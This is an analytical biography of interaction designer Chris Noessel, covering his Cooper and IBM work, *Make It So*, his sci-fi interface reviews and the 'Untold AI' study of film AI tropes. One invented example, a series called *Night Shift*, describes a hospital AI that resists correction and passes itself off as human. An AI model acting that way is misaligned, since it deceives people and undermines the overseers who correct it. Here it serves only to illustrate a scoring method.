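# Chris Noessel: interaction design, science-fiction interfaces and artificial intelligence

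## Career in interaction design, from Ivrea to Cooper and IBM

Christopher Noessel is an American interaction designer and author who has worked in software design for more than thirty years, including about ten at Cooper, a San Francisco design consultancy, and several at IBM. His books include *Make It So* (2012, with Nathan Shedroff), about the interfaces in science-fiction film and television, and two about how to design products that contain artificial intelligence (AI), *Designing Agentive Technology* (2017) and *Designing Assistant Technology* (2026).

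Interaction design means deciding how a product responds to the people who use it. It covers what happens when someone presses a button twice, presses it by mistake or never finds it, whereas graphic design covers how the button looks. For an AI product, an interaction designer may also decide whether the system acts at once or waits for approval, how it indicates uncertainty, and what the user can correct afterwards. A designer's views on AI are of interest because these choices affect whether people use the system well, however capable the model is. Noessel claims no authority on how the models work. When Reeve asked him in *Chris Noessel Discusses Inclusive Assistant and Agentive AI* how engineers might build and understand machine learning more easily, he replied that he was "speaking out of turn", since he did not know engineering practice well and knew the coding details even less.

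Noessel's books on AI depend on a distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI handles one limited kind of task, such as recognising speech or choosing a route, while general AI would handle the full range of tasks that people can. Some time after the 2017 book, Abel interviewed Noessel in *In a World Enabled by Artificial Intelligence, Technical Content Should Become Agentive*. Noessel classed chatbots, Siri and the Amazon Echo as narrow AI. He thought general AI gave designers little to do yet and might be another 25 to 50 years away. That estimate predates the large language models behind current chatbots, which can each write software, tutor algebra and draft letters. It is best read as a record of what a well-informed designer expected at the time.

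### Museums, the dot-com years and Ivrea

Much of the chronology comes from short biographies from conferences and publishers. Several include the same line about his "spidey-sense" going off, so Noessel probably wrote them himself. The biographies give few dates but agree on the order of events.

Noessel started out by co-founding a small agency that made interactive exhibitions and environments for museums, according to *Christopher Noessel*, the biography on his blog scifiinterfaces.com. He then became a director of information design at marchFIRST, an international web consultancy, and helped set up its centre of excellence for interaction design. The company took that name in March 2000 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, so he worked there at the very end of the dot-com boom.

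Noessel then went to graduate school in Italy, where he was one of the founding graduates of the Interaction Design Institute Ivrea. Telecom Italia and Olivetti had founded the institute in 2001. It lasted only about five years as an independent school, and people outside design know it mainly as the birthplace of the Arduino circuit board. Noessel's thesis project, "Fresh", was a service design for lifelong learners. Service designers plan everything a person deals with over time, including the website, the devices, the staff and the order in which they come up, rather than a single screen. Fresh was presented at the MLearn conference in London in 2003.

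Noessel remained interested in learners. In the same biography, which he wrote well before the 2026 book, he mentions an idea for a book on technology that "helps its users get smart enough to not need it".

By 2003 he was living in San Francisco, according to Noessel (2026), in *Designing Assistant Technology*. He worked freelance on visualising the future of counterterrorism and built prototypes of coming technologies for Microsoft. The biographies name these jobs without describing them, so they show the range of his work but little about its quality. His first appearance in print was a co-written chapter on interaction design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems. It appeared in a textbook edited by Simson Garfinkel on RFID, the radio tags that warehouses use to track goods.

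### Cooper and goal-directed design

After Microsoft, Noessel joined Cooper and stayed for a decade, according to *Chris Noessel*, a profile by Rosenfeld Media, the publisher of most of his books. In *Designing for Agents*, a live online talk on 15 October 2015, Noessel (2015) gave his day job as Design Fellow at Cooper. Counting back ten years puts his arrival at about 2005 or 2006.

The IA Conference's *Chris Noessel* lists his roles at Cooper as individual contributor, educator, managing director and Design Fellow. Rosenfeld Media's *Chris Noessel on learning from science fiction interface failures* (2012) introduces him as managing director and practice lead, and Interaction15's *Chris Noessel* (2015) calls him the firm's first Design Fellow. According to the World Building Institute, as practice lead he helped manage the "generators", one of Cooper's two kinds of interaction designer,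 and develop their skills and their ability to lead client projects. His own projects covered health, finance and consumer products, and included devices for telehealth (remote medical care).

Alan Cooper, a programmer best known for his part in creating Visual Basic, had founded the firm in 1992. Its method, goal-directed design, is the subject of the textbook *About Face* and has three main parts. A persona is an invented but specific user whom designers build from patterns in their interviews and observations of real people. A goal is what that persona wants to be true at the end, as opposed to the tasks needed to get there. A scenario is a short story in which the persona reaches the goal with the help of a product that does not exist yet. The distinction between goals and tasks matters because tasks change with technology and goals mostly do not. *About Face* gives the example of travelling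 from St Louis to San Francisco. Travellers in 1850 wanted speed, comfort and safety, as travellers do today, but they took a covered wagon and a rifle instead of flying unarmed.

In an invented example, a hospital wants a blood-pressure monitor for patients to use at home. The designers visit patients and notice that age explains less than they expected and that patients differ mainly in how they react to a reading. Some log every reading, while others leave the device in a drawer because a high one frightens them. To represent the second group, the designers describe Ruth, who is 71 and lives alone. Her goals are to know whether she needs to do anything today and to avoid a pointless trip to the hospital. Taking her blood pressure is a chore she puts up with rather than a goal.

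The scenario follows Ruth through one morning. She straps on the cuff, the monitor compares the reading with her last two weeks, and the screen shows that she is within her usual range. On a bad day, the monitor offers to send the figures to her nurse. The designers draw up their requirements from this story: the monitor must store past readings, show plainly whether a new one is in the usual range, and be able to send the figures to the nurse. They sketch screens only after that. The zoomable chart that would have headed an ordinary list of features never comes up, because Ruth has no use for it.

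Ruth is the method's weak point because nobody can say how many real patients she represents. The method also depends on good research, since a team that skips the interviews can easily invent a Ruth who wants what the team already planned to build.

Alan Cooper wrote the first edition of *About Face* alone in 1995, and sources credit Noessel only with the fourth. UXLx's *Chris Noessel* (2016) names his co-authors as Cooper, Robert Reimann and David Cronin. Noessel has said that he helped to modernise the book after a gap of six years, though it was closer to seven, since the third edition came out in 2007. The gap covered most of the early history of the smartphone, so the fourth edition added material on mobile apps, touch interfaces and differing screen sizes. It also moved to full colour.

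Abel's interview, IxDA's *Chris Noessel* (2016) and UXmatters' *Christopher Noessel* date the book to 2015, while Noessel's own biography, Rosenfeld Media and Reeve date it to 2014. The correct year is 2014, because Wiley put the book on sale that September.

### Pair design

Noessel has a better claim to pair design, Cooper's other well-known practice. O'Reilly's *Chris Noessel* describes him as instrumental in crafting it. Two designers work on the same problem at the same time, much as two programmers share a keyboard in pair programming, but they have different jobs. The generator proposes solutions, usually by drawing them. The partner, whom Cooper called a synthesizer, tests each proposal against the persona and the scenario, asks about cases the drawing leaves out, and keeps track of what they have decided.

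For the blood-pressure monitor, the generator might sketch a large red warning for a high reading. The partner points out that Ruth belongs to the group that hides the device in a drawer, and that she will put it back there if she sees red. The partner also asks what Ruth sees when the nurse is off duty. The generator then draws again. The roles are split on the theory that people who have just had an idea are badly placed to attack it, and that a lone designer tends either to become too attached to the first sketch or to reject it before it is finished. The firm pays two salaries for one design, and a pair who get on too well may stop testing each other's ideas. Noessel and Gretchen Anderson described the practice for other firms in *Pair Design* (2016). The evidence for it comes mainly from the experience of people who work this way, which is useful but does not show that pairs produce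 better designs than the same two people working separately.

Noessel seems most interested in the generator's side of the job, coming up with things. At the 2016 UXLx conference in Lisbon, he gave a talk on how people think new thoughts, with examples from divination to Oulipo, the French group of writers who compose under strict artificial rules. A book on what he calls "generative randomness" has been on his list of future projects for years.

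Noessel brought both Cooper practices to his work on AI. At the same conference he taught a workshop on AI that does work on a user's behalf. UXLx advised participants to have a working knowledge of user-centred or goal-directed design, and the programme included persona-focused scenarios and working in pairs. The two subjects are closely related. If Ruth never wanted to take her blood pressure, a device that takes it without troubling her serves her goal better than one with a better-designed button. In his 2015 talk, Noessel claimed more generally that such systems deliver on the promises of user-centred design "more than ever before".

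### IBM

Noessel joined IBM between October 2015, when he was still at Cooper, and 23 May 2017, when the Rosenfeld Review podcast episode *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2017) introduced him as IBM's Global Practice Design Lead for Transportation. The biographies that IxDA and UXLx published in 2016 name no employer, which is consistent with a job change that year but doesn't prove it.

He still held the travel and transportation post in March 2018 if SXSW's *Christopher Noessel* (2018) is up to date. It may not be, because it describes him as "currently writing" a book on narrow AI that had come out the year before. He briefly described the work to Abel as bringing IBM's design practice to products and clients, with a good deal of international teaching and speaking, but neither man named a product.

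By 2019 he had moved to Watson, IBM's brand for AI products, named after the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. UX London's *About Chris Noessel* (2019) gives his title as Senior Designer for Watson Customer Engagement, while UXmatters gives it as Senior Design Lead for Watson Customer Experience. He also sat on the advisory board of AI Policy Futures, an initiative of Arizona State University and the Open Technology Institute.

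The best-documented part of Noessel's time at IBM is his work with the Design for AI guild, a company-wide community for designers who work on AI. He was leading it in 2019, when he set up a small team within it to study whether technology erodes its users' skills. In April 2023, as a Design Principal and the guild's community lead, he gave a conference talk on its work. Noessel (2023) explained in *Equipping designers to design for AI at IBM* that the company had pockets of people who knew how to design for AI, but Katrina Alcorn, its new head of design, wanted excellence to be "pervasive". The guild chose to decentralise so that every designer at IBM, rather than a few specialists, would have the necessary skills.

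In a 2026 interview with Martelaro and Saffer, who teach human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, Noessel recalled asking IBM's product managers where their designers were weak. The guild had been concentrating on the cutting edge, but the managers said the fundamentals were the bigger problem. He responded with a four- or five-day workshop on how the models and algorithms work, which he taught at IBM's studio in Kochi, India, among other places. He also worked with the team behind Maximo, IBM's software for maintaining infrastructure and equipment, on a feature meant to keep its users in practice.

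Noessel left IBM after April 2023 and no later than March 2026, probably towards the end of that range. He told Martelaro and Saffer that the polling and the workshop belonged to his "last couple of months at IBM", and he spoke of them as past. The news discussed in the same episode dates it to March 2026, and he was already writing the 2026 book when he built the workshop. Rosenfeld Media's *Christopher Noessel*, a page for a conference in September 2026, still lists him as "Author & Design Principal, IBM". The interview is better evidence than that heading, which looks out of date because the text below it describes his IBM work in the past tense. He was due to teach a full-day session at the conference on 23 September, titled "Designing AI to Make Users Smarter".

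## What designers can learn from fictional interfaces

Until the product ships, a design scenario like the one about Ruth and her blood-pressure monitor is fiction, with an invented patient and an invented product. *Make It So* starts from this likeness between design and science fiction. Noessel published the book in September 2012 with Nathan Shedroff, who chaired an MBA programme in design strategy at California College of the Arts. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a set of short answers taken from the book, points out that designers put personas in scenarios to describe a possible interface, while film-makers put characters in stories to describe a possible future.

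If that is right, designers can study a film scene much as they would study a prototype. The film-makers have had to decide what a device looks like, where its controls are, and what happens when a character with a goal and very little time uses them. Designers can look for problems in those choices before anyone pays to build the device. Film-makers can also show technology that no laboratory can make yet, because they don't have to get it working. Films don't have to predict the future to be useful in this way, and a bad device may be as useful to study as a good one.

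### From the 2009 talk to the book

In *Make It So*, a talk at the dConstruct design conference in Brighton, Shedroff and Noessel (2009) presented the results of three years of watching films and television. They used a database of about 6,000 tagged images to trace how ideas about interfaces pass between fiction and real products. Shedroff told UX Booth that he had the idea in 1988 or 1989.

In their model, real products and science fiction influence each other. Real products give film-makers metaphors that an audience already knows. In *Metropolis* (1927), the master of the city makes a video call by tuning a dial, as if looking for a radio station, then picking up a telephone. In *Buck Rogers* (1939), a general works his videophone with simple knobs like those on a television set. Science fiction in turn inspires individual designers, sets the public's expectations, shapes how people relate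 socially to machines, and proposes new ways to operate them.

The best example of direct inspiration comes from Douglas Caldwell, who worked on terrain maps for the US Army. In 2000 his teenage son persuaded him to see *X-Men*, in which a table top rises into a three-dimensional map. Within three years Caldwell was working with a company called XenoTran on a real version of the map. Computer-controlled pins push up a rubber sheet, and a projector displays a satellite image on it.

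The link between the *Star Trek* communicator and Motorola's StarTAC flip phone of 1996 is weaker. At dConstruct, Shedroff conceded that he and Noessel had not found the engineers and could not show a direct link. In a later podcast episode with both men, 99% Invisible's *Future Screens are Mostly Blue*, the story is that engineers at Argonne National Laboratory told Motorola its earlier phone opened the wrong way and should flip upwards, as on *Star Trek*. Listeners pointed out below the episode that a thumb opens a phone upwards more easily, so even if the story is true, Motorola's designers could have arrived at the same design without *Star Trek*.

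### From a scene to a lesson

In *Make It So*, Shedroff and Noessel define an interface as "all parts of a thing that enable its use". This includes a lightsaber's handle and button but not its blade. They only used examples that they could see and hear in use over time and that stayed the same from scene to scene. They therefore drew on live-action and 3D-animated film and television, and excluded novels, comics and most hand-drawn animation. H. G. Wells, for instance, describes two levers on his time machine, but a reader can't tell how long they are or whether they are within easy reach.

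For the chapter on gesture, excerpted in Smashing Magazine as *What Sci-Fi Tells Interaction Designers About Gestural Interfaces* (2013), for example, they collected scenes, dating back to 1951, in which characters control machines by moving their hands. No film explains its gestures, so they worked out each meaning from what the character does and what happens on screen. Seven gestures recur across the films: wave to activate, push to move, turn to rotate, swipe to dismiss, point or touch to select, extend the hand to shoot, and pinch or spread to change size.

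Shedroff and Noessel then compared these seven gestures with what real users need. Most of the gestures copy something people do to physical objects, and they work well for that but don't help with abstract commands. When Tony Stark wants a wireframe model in *Iron Man 2*, he asks his computer for it aloud. The lesson for designers is to use gesture for simple physical manipulation and language for abstractions. They also noticed that films rarely show anyone adjusting the volume, a gap that a real product could fill. Cupping a hand over an ear would be a natural way to turn the sound down.

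### Apologetics, and what a film can hide

Some of the book's ideas come from apparent mistakes in fictional interfaces. Shedroff and Noessel ask what would make such an interface sensible, a practice they call "apologetics", a word borrowed from theology. Their standard example is the video call in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Dr Floyd, on a space station, calls his small daughter on Earth. She presses buttons on the videophone at random while he talks, but the buttons make no sound and the call continues.

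Noessel admitted at dConstruct that the missing sound might be "a bit of film-making oversight", but he chose to credit the director, Stanley Kubrick, because treating it as deliberate suggests a design idea. The phone may have detected that its user is a child and ignored her input. He contrasted this with a scene in *The Fifth Element* (1997), in which the villain, Zorg, chokes on a cherry pit and hits every button on his desk. The desk carries out the commands and sends shirts flying around the office, when it should detect his panic and call for help.

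Apologetics produces an idea but doesn't test it. A team building the child-proof phone would still have to work out how the phone could tell random presses from a child's attempt to call an ambulance. In the terms of Cooper's pair design, apologetics does the generator's job but not the synthesizer's.

The gesture interface in *Minority Report* (2002) has the opposite problem, because it looks better than it is. Detective John Anderton stands before a wall of video and sorts it with sweeping movements of his gloved hands. The film shows one fault when Anderton reaches out to shake a visitor's hand and the system treats the movement as a command, sliding his work off the screen. It doesn't show the physical strain. At dConstruct, Shedroff told the audience that filming kept stopping because Tom Cruise's arms got tired. The book describes this only as "Hollywood rumor", but whether or not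 it is true, few people can keep their hands moving above heart level for long.

In the talk, Shedroff said that, as a general rule, what works for an audience works for a user, and gave the tired arms as an exception. The rule is most plausible for legibility, because a viewer, much like a user in a hurry, has a few seconds to understand what a device is doing. The rule is much less plausible for effort, errors and boredom, because the viewer doesn't have to use the device for eight hours.

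### The blog, its grades and its awards

Noessel has continued the work on scifiinterfaces.com, where he also published his "Untold AI" series. He usually reviews a film over several posts, starting with an overview and a plot summary, then covering one interface at a time, and ending with a report card. On the report card, he gives up to four points each for how believable the interfaces are, how well they inform the story, and how well they equip the characters to achieve their goals. The total out of twelve puts the film in one of four tiers: Dreck, Matinée, Must-see or Blockbuster.

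| Film | Believable | Informs the story | Equips the characters | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Trek: Section 31* | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | Blockbuster |
| *Black Panther* | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | Blockbuster |
| *Metropolis* | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | Must-see |
| *Blade Runner* | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Matinée |
| *The Rocky Horror Picture Show* | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Matinée |
| *Soylent Green* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Dreck |

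In all six films the interfaces do more for the story than for the characters who use them. That isn't true of every film on the site. *Children of Men* has full marks, and so does *The Fifth Element*, despite the poor design of Zorg's desk.

The grades are one critic's judgement, and for years Noessel applied them loosely. In *Report Cards*, a post on Sci-fi interfaces from autumn 2026, he admitted that some letter grades did not match their points and that some totals were added up wrong. He wrote the rules down for the first time and had the site calculate the grades on all 28 cards. Five films changed tier, although he did not change the underlying points.

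The Fritzes are Noessel's annual awards for interfaces in feature films. The three main categories are Best Believable, Best Narrative and Best Interfaces, which is for films that do well in both believability and narrative. Sci-fi interfaces' *The Fritzes 2026 Winners* (2026) lists *The Running Man*, *Elio* and *Star Trek: Section 31* as the respective winners.

Noessel kept the site active in 2025 and 2026, announcing winners in both years. In 2026 he also reviewed *Section 31* at length and, that autumn, covered *The Rocky Horror Picture Show* after the death of its star, Tim Curry. He has less evidence that people read the site, and remarked that it "often feels like speaking into the void".

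One of the *Rocky Horror* posts is written as a citation from the US workplace-safety regulator, dated 6 October 2026, against the mad scientist Frank-N-Furter. Earlier posts had covered the individual instruments in his laboratory. In this one, a fictional inspector treats the control panel as one system and asks whether a person under pressure could tell what it is doing.

The inspector finds that Frank-N-Furter gives orders from across the room, where he can't read anything on the panel. He knows a command has gone through only because he sees his servant's arm move. The boxes are the same red whether they are on or off, and only the angle of one handle among several identical ones distinguishes an idle panel from one about to turn somebody to stone. When that weapon fires, a green light flashes briefly and leaves no record. Steam pours out during normal operation, so the staff have learned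 to ignore a possible sign of a fault. Four people use the panel, including an untrained houseguest, and they have no procedure for handing over control.

The most useful finding is that a lowered switch handle shows that someone has asked for a circuit to close, but not that it has closed. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant met the same fault in 1979, when a panel light indicated that a relief valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The inspector concludes that the owner could redesign every instrument and still deserve the citation. Engineers learned the lesson about switches from accidents, though, and the film illustrates it memorably.

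### Objections to the method

Noessel and Shedroff accept that film-makers design interfaces for plot and spectacle. They call the comparison with real products "unfair", because a fictional interface is on screen for seconds and its makers can ignore cost and usability. They reply in the FAQ that designers can't help watching critically, and that outsiders produce both blunders and inspired ideas. This justifies looking to films for ideas, but not treating a common film convention as evidence that it works.

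It can be hard to tell why film interfaces share a convention. Shedroff and Noessel averaged the colour of film interfaces for each year from 1968 to 2011 and found that most were blue. Noessel suggested that blue seems unnatural because it is rare in nature. Commenters on 99% Invisible's page offered a more practical explanation, that skin tones stand out against blue. One who had designed screens for a television show recalled a producer rejecting other colours. Shedroff and Noessel acknowledge that the seven gestures, too, may recur either because they make intuitive sense or because film-makers copy each other, and only tests with users could show which.

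The choice of examples is another weakness. Shedroff and Noessel say that most of their material is American, that they sometimes preferred a famous example and sometimes an unsung one, and that they had "barely scratched the surface". The podcast's producers, however, credited them with cataloguing virtually every interface in every science-fiction film of the period. Shedroff and Noessel also say they took their lessons from the films instead of looking for films to fit known principles, so they omit any standard principle that no film suggested. This guards against one kind of cherry-picking, but readers still can't tell how many scenes contradicted a lesson.

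With apologetics, a sufficiently inventive fan can excuse anything. In the *Star Wars* films, Queen Amidala appears to use the same button to send a hologram, open a star chart and land a ship. The podcast's listeners proposed that it was an Enter key, that it confirmed a command she had thought, that the ship had been following her conversation, and that the computer was in a different mode each time. The films don't show which explanation is right, but that matters little to a designer looking for ideas, since each describes a possible product.

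Noessel told Rosenfeld Media that some fictional interfaces are "just nonsensical even after careful consideration". In his Sci-fi interfaces review of the doomsday weapon in *Star Trek: Section 31*, he considered the excuse that an obscure control might keep strangers from setting it off, but rejected that excuse because an accidental activation would be too catastrophic. He has no written rule for when an excuse fails, so he relies on his judgement.

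The book was received warmly. In *Not So Strange, These Fictions*, a review for *User Experience Magazine*, Gaffney (2012) liked that it lets designers "consider what we know in a new context". The authors similarly think that good fictional interfaces often remind designers of familiar principles, while bad ones provide the surprises. The cover endorsements carry less weight because one is from Alan Cooper, whose firm employed Noessel, and another is from Mark Coleran, a designer of film interfaces whom the authors had interviewed for the project.

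### What researchers have found

Researchers have barely begun to test whether science fiction improves real interfaces. In *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2018) described the existing evidence of influence as mostly anecdotal and criticised some earlier surveys for selection bias.

In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, for the term "science fiction" and its variants. Only 83 papers contained a match, and in 31 of those the mention was trivial, such as a film genre in a study of recommendations. The remaining 52 papers made up about 0.9% of the total. Sixteen were about design theory, ten about robots and AI, nine about new kinds of interaction, nine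 about visions of computing, and eight about modifying the human body. Thirty-seven of the 52 dated from 2010 or later, though the team did not adjust for the growth of the conference.

The search would have missed papers that name a film without using the term, and Jordan and colleagues suspect that researchers take more from science fiction than they cite. In one of their clearest examples, the inventors of a 2008 technique for simultaneously viewing distant parts of a large display credited the folding of space in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, a novel and therefore in a medium that *Make It So* excludes. A citation count can't show whether the fiction made any of these designs better.

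*Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (2025), a study of the devices in a Japanese comic, still describes science fiction as a largely untapped opportunity for the field. In *SciFi-VIS*, Günther, Méndez and colleagues (2026) proposed a workshop on science fiction and data visualisation because researchers lacked a systematic understanding of how the two affect each other. They listed Noessel's blog among the existing resources.

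*Santiago's A.T. Field* (Graells-Garrido, Pérez-Messina and Gaete, 2026), written for that workshop, comes closest to testing the idea that a fictional interface can serve as a prototype. It rebuilds a diagnostic display from the 1995 animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* as a working map of Santiago, Chile. The original display shows an invader spreading across a grid of hexagons. The map divides the city into 9,025 hexagons and shows how easily residents can walk to pharmacies, supermarkets, banks and health services.

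The television display only had to look plausible, but every colour and movement on the map had to represent a quantity. The saturated colours caused difficulties for colour-blind users, the constant motion conflicted with browser settings that limit animation, and the scanning effect slowed the system if the programmers built it the obvious way. The team found technical ways to reduce these problems, though they did not test the final colours for colour-blindness. They did not resolve their worry that a display designed for an alien attack might make a city's residents look like a threat. Planners have not yet used the map, and Graells-Garrido and colleagues leave it to a future study to compare the animated version with a static map of the same data.

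## Untold AI: comparing science fiction with AI experts' concerns

Noessel reviews films by judging how well a fictional machine serves the characters. In the 2018 series Sci-fi interfaces' *Untold AI*, he asked which stories about AI audiences should be getting but are not. He said in *Untold AI video*, a conference talk from June 2020, that he asked this because most people know AI through science fiction. He thinks it shapes what they expect of real AI, and so how they talk about it, work with it and vote on it. If films kept misleading people in the same ways, he wanted to ask film-makers for different stories, though not for propaganda.

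The question came out of a retreat in September 2017 at the Juvet Landscape Hotel in Norway, the setting of the robot film *Ex Machina*. Budd (2017) explained in *Norwegian A.I. Retreat* that he organised it to get a more realistic view of AI than the press offered. His 20 or so guests came from design, the arts and academia, and were interested in AI but not specialists in it. Eight people joined Noessel's workshop. They wrote every screen AI they could think of on red sticky notes and grouped the notes by theme. Noessel started a yellow set for warnings from AI researchers, but time ran out and he finished the comparison at home.

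The whole group also published the Juvet Agenda. In its introduction, reprinted in Big Medium's *The Juvet Agenda* (2017), the group admits to "more questions than answers". In *AI and the Juvet Agenda*, Follett (2017) describes the agenda's four main areas: who holds power over AI; whether AI is fair, open and genuine; how it affects the welfare of people and society; and what to do about it.

### How the comparison works

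Noessel took the examples from Juvet and added titles from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The list on Sci-fi interfaces had reached 120 films and television shows, starting with *Metropolis* in 1927, by the time he looked at where they came from. He left out technology he considered too mundane, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*. He also left out some comedies because he couldn't tell which features of the AI were part of the joke. He counted a film with several AIs once, since viewers draw their conclusions from the whole story.

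For each title he asked what an audience would reasonably conclude about real AI, regardless of the film-maker's intention, and called the answer a takeaway. He argued that viewers may fairly take a story's AI as typical unless the story marks it as unusual. The AI in *Demon Seed* is evil from start to finish, so he tagged that film "AI will be evil". One story can have several takeaways, and Sci-fi interfaces lists 35 in all. The three most common, in order, are that AI will be a useful servant, that evil people will use AI for evil, and that AI will try to subjugate us.

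Noessel then collected manifestos by groups that think about the long-term direction of AI, including one from the Asilomar conference of AI researchers. He condensed them into a single list of imperatives, or things people should do about AI, such as funding research or keeping AI free from bias.

Noessel's last step was to link the two lists. He linked the takeaway that AI will seek to subjugate us, for instance, to two imperatives: that AI must not do what we don't want it to do, and that the goals of general AI must match ours. He then used his spreadsheet to find the imperatives with no takeaway, which are the untold stories, and the takeaways with no imperative, which he calls "pure fiction".

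### The untold stories

In June 2018, Sci-fi interfaces reported that 22 imperatives appeared on screen and 27 did not. Noessel sorted them into five groups. The counts below come from his printed lists and, for public policy, include only the specific laws he names.

| Group | On screen | Absent | An absent imperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the right AI | 11 | 7 | AI should show how confident it is in a decision |
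| Build the AI right | 2 | 7 | Involve a wider range of people |
| Manage the risks | 8 | 6 | Manage the upheaval in labour markets |
| Monitor AI | 1 | 1 | Find new measures of what AI can do |
| Encourage an accurate cultural narrative | 0 | 4 | Avoid overhyping AI |

The absent imperatives add up to 25, two fewer than his total. His totals are therefore approximate, but the difference is too small to affect his argument.

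Noessel's main explanation is that some subjects film badly. Development is slow and repetitive, and the product often looks wrong until it is nearly finished, so films skip the process or squeeze it into a montage. A story about monitoring has to explain both an AI and the system that monitors it, which leaves less room for a plot.

Even the groups that films cover well have gaps, which need a different explanation. Helpful and hostile AIs are common on screen, but films rarely explain why they turned out that way. *Star Wars*, for example, doesn't explain why the droid BB-8 is good. Noessel blames audiences' lack of knowledge and producers' lack of incentive. Viewers who know little about AI may find a computer that becomes sentient after a champagne spill, as in *Electric Dreams*, just as plausible as one that tricks people into letting it escape. Producers pay for whatever they think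 viewers will accept. He sees better-informed audiences as the main solution, but concedes that the problem is circular, since audiences learn about AI partly from films.

He also gave writers plots to start from. In one, the AIs on five colony ships have developed differently because of their crews. Four ships are lost, each through failing to manage one of the risks, and only the slowest and most cautious survives.

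The 12 pure-fiction takeaways (the post describes only 11) are the stories that Noessel would like film-makers to drop, or at least audiences to recognise as fantasy. He gives four reasons why AI professionals might not care about them:

- General AI is still a long way off, so it is too early to worry about AIs as citizens.
- AI will mostly be what people program it to be, so it won't be born evil, suddenly develop feelings or learn by itself to value life.
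- Some stories are really about people, such as those in which humans copy themselves into machines.
- Some things go without saying, such as that software can be copied along with its faults.

In July 2018 Noessel put the whole analysis on a poster, with lines running from each film through its takeaways to the imperatives and manifestos. The number of absent imperatives had risen to 29 because he had added Google's new AI Principles and the Juvet Agenda. He also added an item from the Agenda to both lists, that AI will enable or require new models of governance, and found a fair number of films that fitted it. Luehr and Noessel also used the data in *Stories about A.I. in 100+ years of sci-fi movies*, a separate visualisation entered for a design award.

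### Scoring the films

Noessel also ranked the titles by how well they "stick to the science". He gave a title one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and subtracted five for each myth. He then multiplied the result by its Rotten Tomatoes score, the percentage of critics who reviewed the title favourably.

In an invented series, *Night Shift*, an AI runs a hospital. It resists correction, pursues its targets by methods no doctor would accept, and pretends to be human on the phone, which earns the series three points. In the last episode, lightning hits the server and the AI falls in love, a myth that lowers the total to minus two. If 80 per cent of critics liked the series, its final score is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Without this myth, it would have been 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

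The formula fails for negative scores. If only 20 per cent of critics had liked *Night Shift*, its score would have improved to −0.4. This matters little at the top of the table, where the scores are positive, but it makes the formula useless for finding the worst offenders.

*Person of Interest* (2011–2016) came first by a wide margin, followed by *Alien*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *2001*. In the series, a small team uses a carefully constrained surveillance AI to prevent crimes, and later has to fight an unconstrained rival. Noessel was impressed that the series avoided the myths for five years, despite having so many chances to slip up. He didn't adjust for length, so the long run also gave it more chances to collect points.

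*The Terminator* came eighth, which seems inconsistent with Noessel's complaint elsewhere in the series that the *Terminator* films keep alive the myth that AI is inherently evil. His ratings data also pose a problem for him. He warned producers that shows in which AI spontaneously becomes sentient average only 42 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes, but the takeaway with the highest average, 96 per cent, is that AI will not be able to fool us, which he classes as pure fiction. That takeaway is also the rarest of the 35, so its average is based on very few shows.

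### How far to trust the results

Noessel did all the tagging himself. On Sci-fi interfaces, he called the takeaways "more of a craft than a science" and said the list of imperatives came from "just me and my interpretive skills". The usual check would be to have a second person tag the same titles independently and see how often the two agreed.

Noessel's own posts suggest that a second tagger working from the same material would disagree with him in places. He lists the imperative to build superintelligent AIs that balance each other as absent from the screen, yet "Multiple AIs balance each other" is one of his takeaways, and he praised *Colossus* for showing it. He also lists as absent the imperative to keep AI out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors, although the fifth-placed film, *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, is about a crime-prevention system that a corrupt government has hacked.

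The fifth group is empty partly because of the method. Its imperatives are about informing the public and legislators, and as Noessel recognised, they concern how to tell stories rather than what to put in them. A film that portrayed AI accurately throughout would not count unless its plot was about AI hype or AI education, so the empty group is only weak evidence that films are inaccurate.

US companies made or co-produced 103 of the 120 titles in the sample. Sci-fi interfaces acknowledges that the survey and its sources probably favour English-language work. India makes nearly three times as many films as the United States but has only four titles in the sample, which Noessel took as a sign that Indian film-makers are less interested in AI. He may be right, but English-language lists that missed Indian films would produce the same result. In 2026, Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona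 State University, compiled a larger set of 169 AI films. A set like this could show whether the gaps Noessel found depend on his choice of titles, but not whether they depend on his tags.

The manifestos have a similar problem. Noessel at first left out the Juvet Agenda because he was one of its main contributors and wanted the result to be "more objective". He then added it for the poster and found that it was the most connected manifesto. That may reflect its breadth, but it may also reflect Noessel's own part in the process, since he helped to write the Agenda, turned its questions into imperatives and drew the links. The Agenda also isn't really a statement of what AI experts want, because Budd deliberately looked beyond them for his guests. The organisers' own account, Clearleft's *the artificial intelligence retreat team*, concedes that so few people were bound to have a particular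 angle. The June figure of 27 absences is better to quote because it predates the Agenda's inclusion.

A story missing from the screen may exist in print. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, scored books, stories and films by how closely they foresaw AI's development, and ranked Ted Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* first. Its characters spend years teaching and correcting digital creatures, their employer collapses, and they struggle to pay for a move to a new platform. Noessel found almost nothing of this kind in films. Yu measured foresight rather than agreement with manifestos, but the novella supports Noessel's view that the slow work of building AI is more a problem for film than for storytelling in general.

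### What has aged since 2018

Noessel's statement that general AI was a long way off has held up worst, along with the similar estimate he gave Abel. Yu notes that within a few years AI went from widely used chatbots to agents that discover new mathematics. People can still argue about whether to call this general AI, but Noessel's reason for putting off the questions that depend on it no longer holds.

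One of those questions was whether an AI could be a person. In 2018 Noessel called it important but of no concrete relevance until general AI was close. Budd, too, had classed robot rights as a thought experiment after Juvet. In 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Finn (2026) cites such claims in discussing how to govern AI in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Although they don't show that any chatbot is a person, they show that people began to treat the question as relevant without waiting for experts to agree that general AI had arrived.

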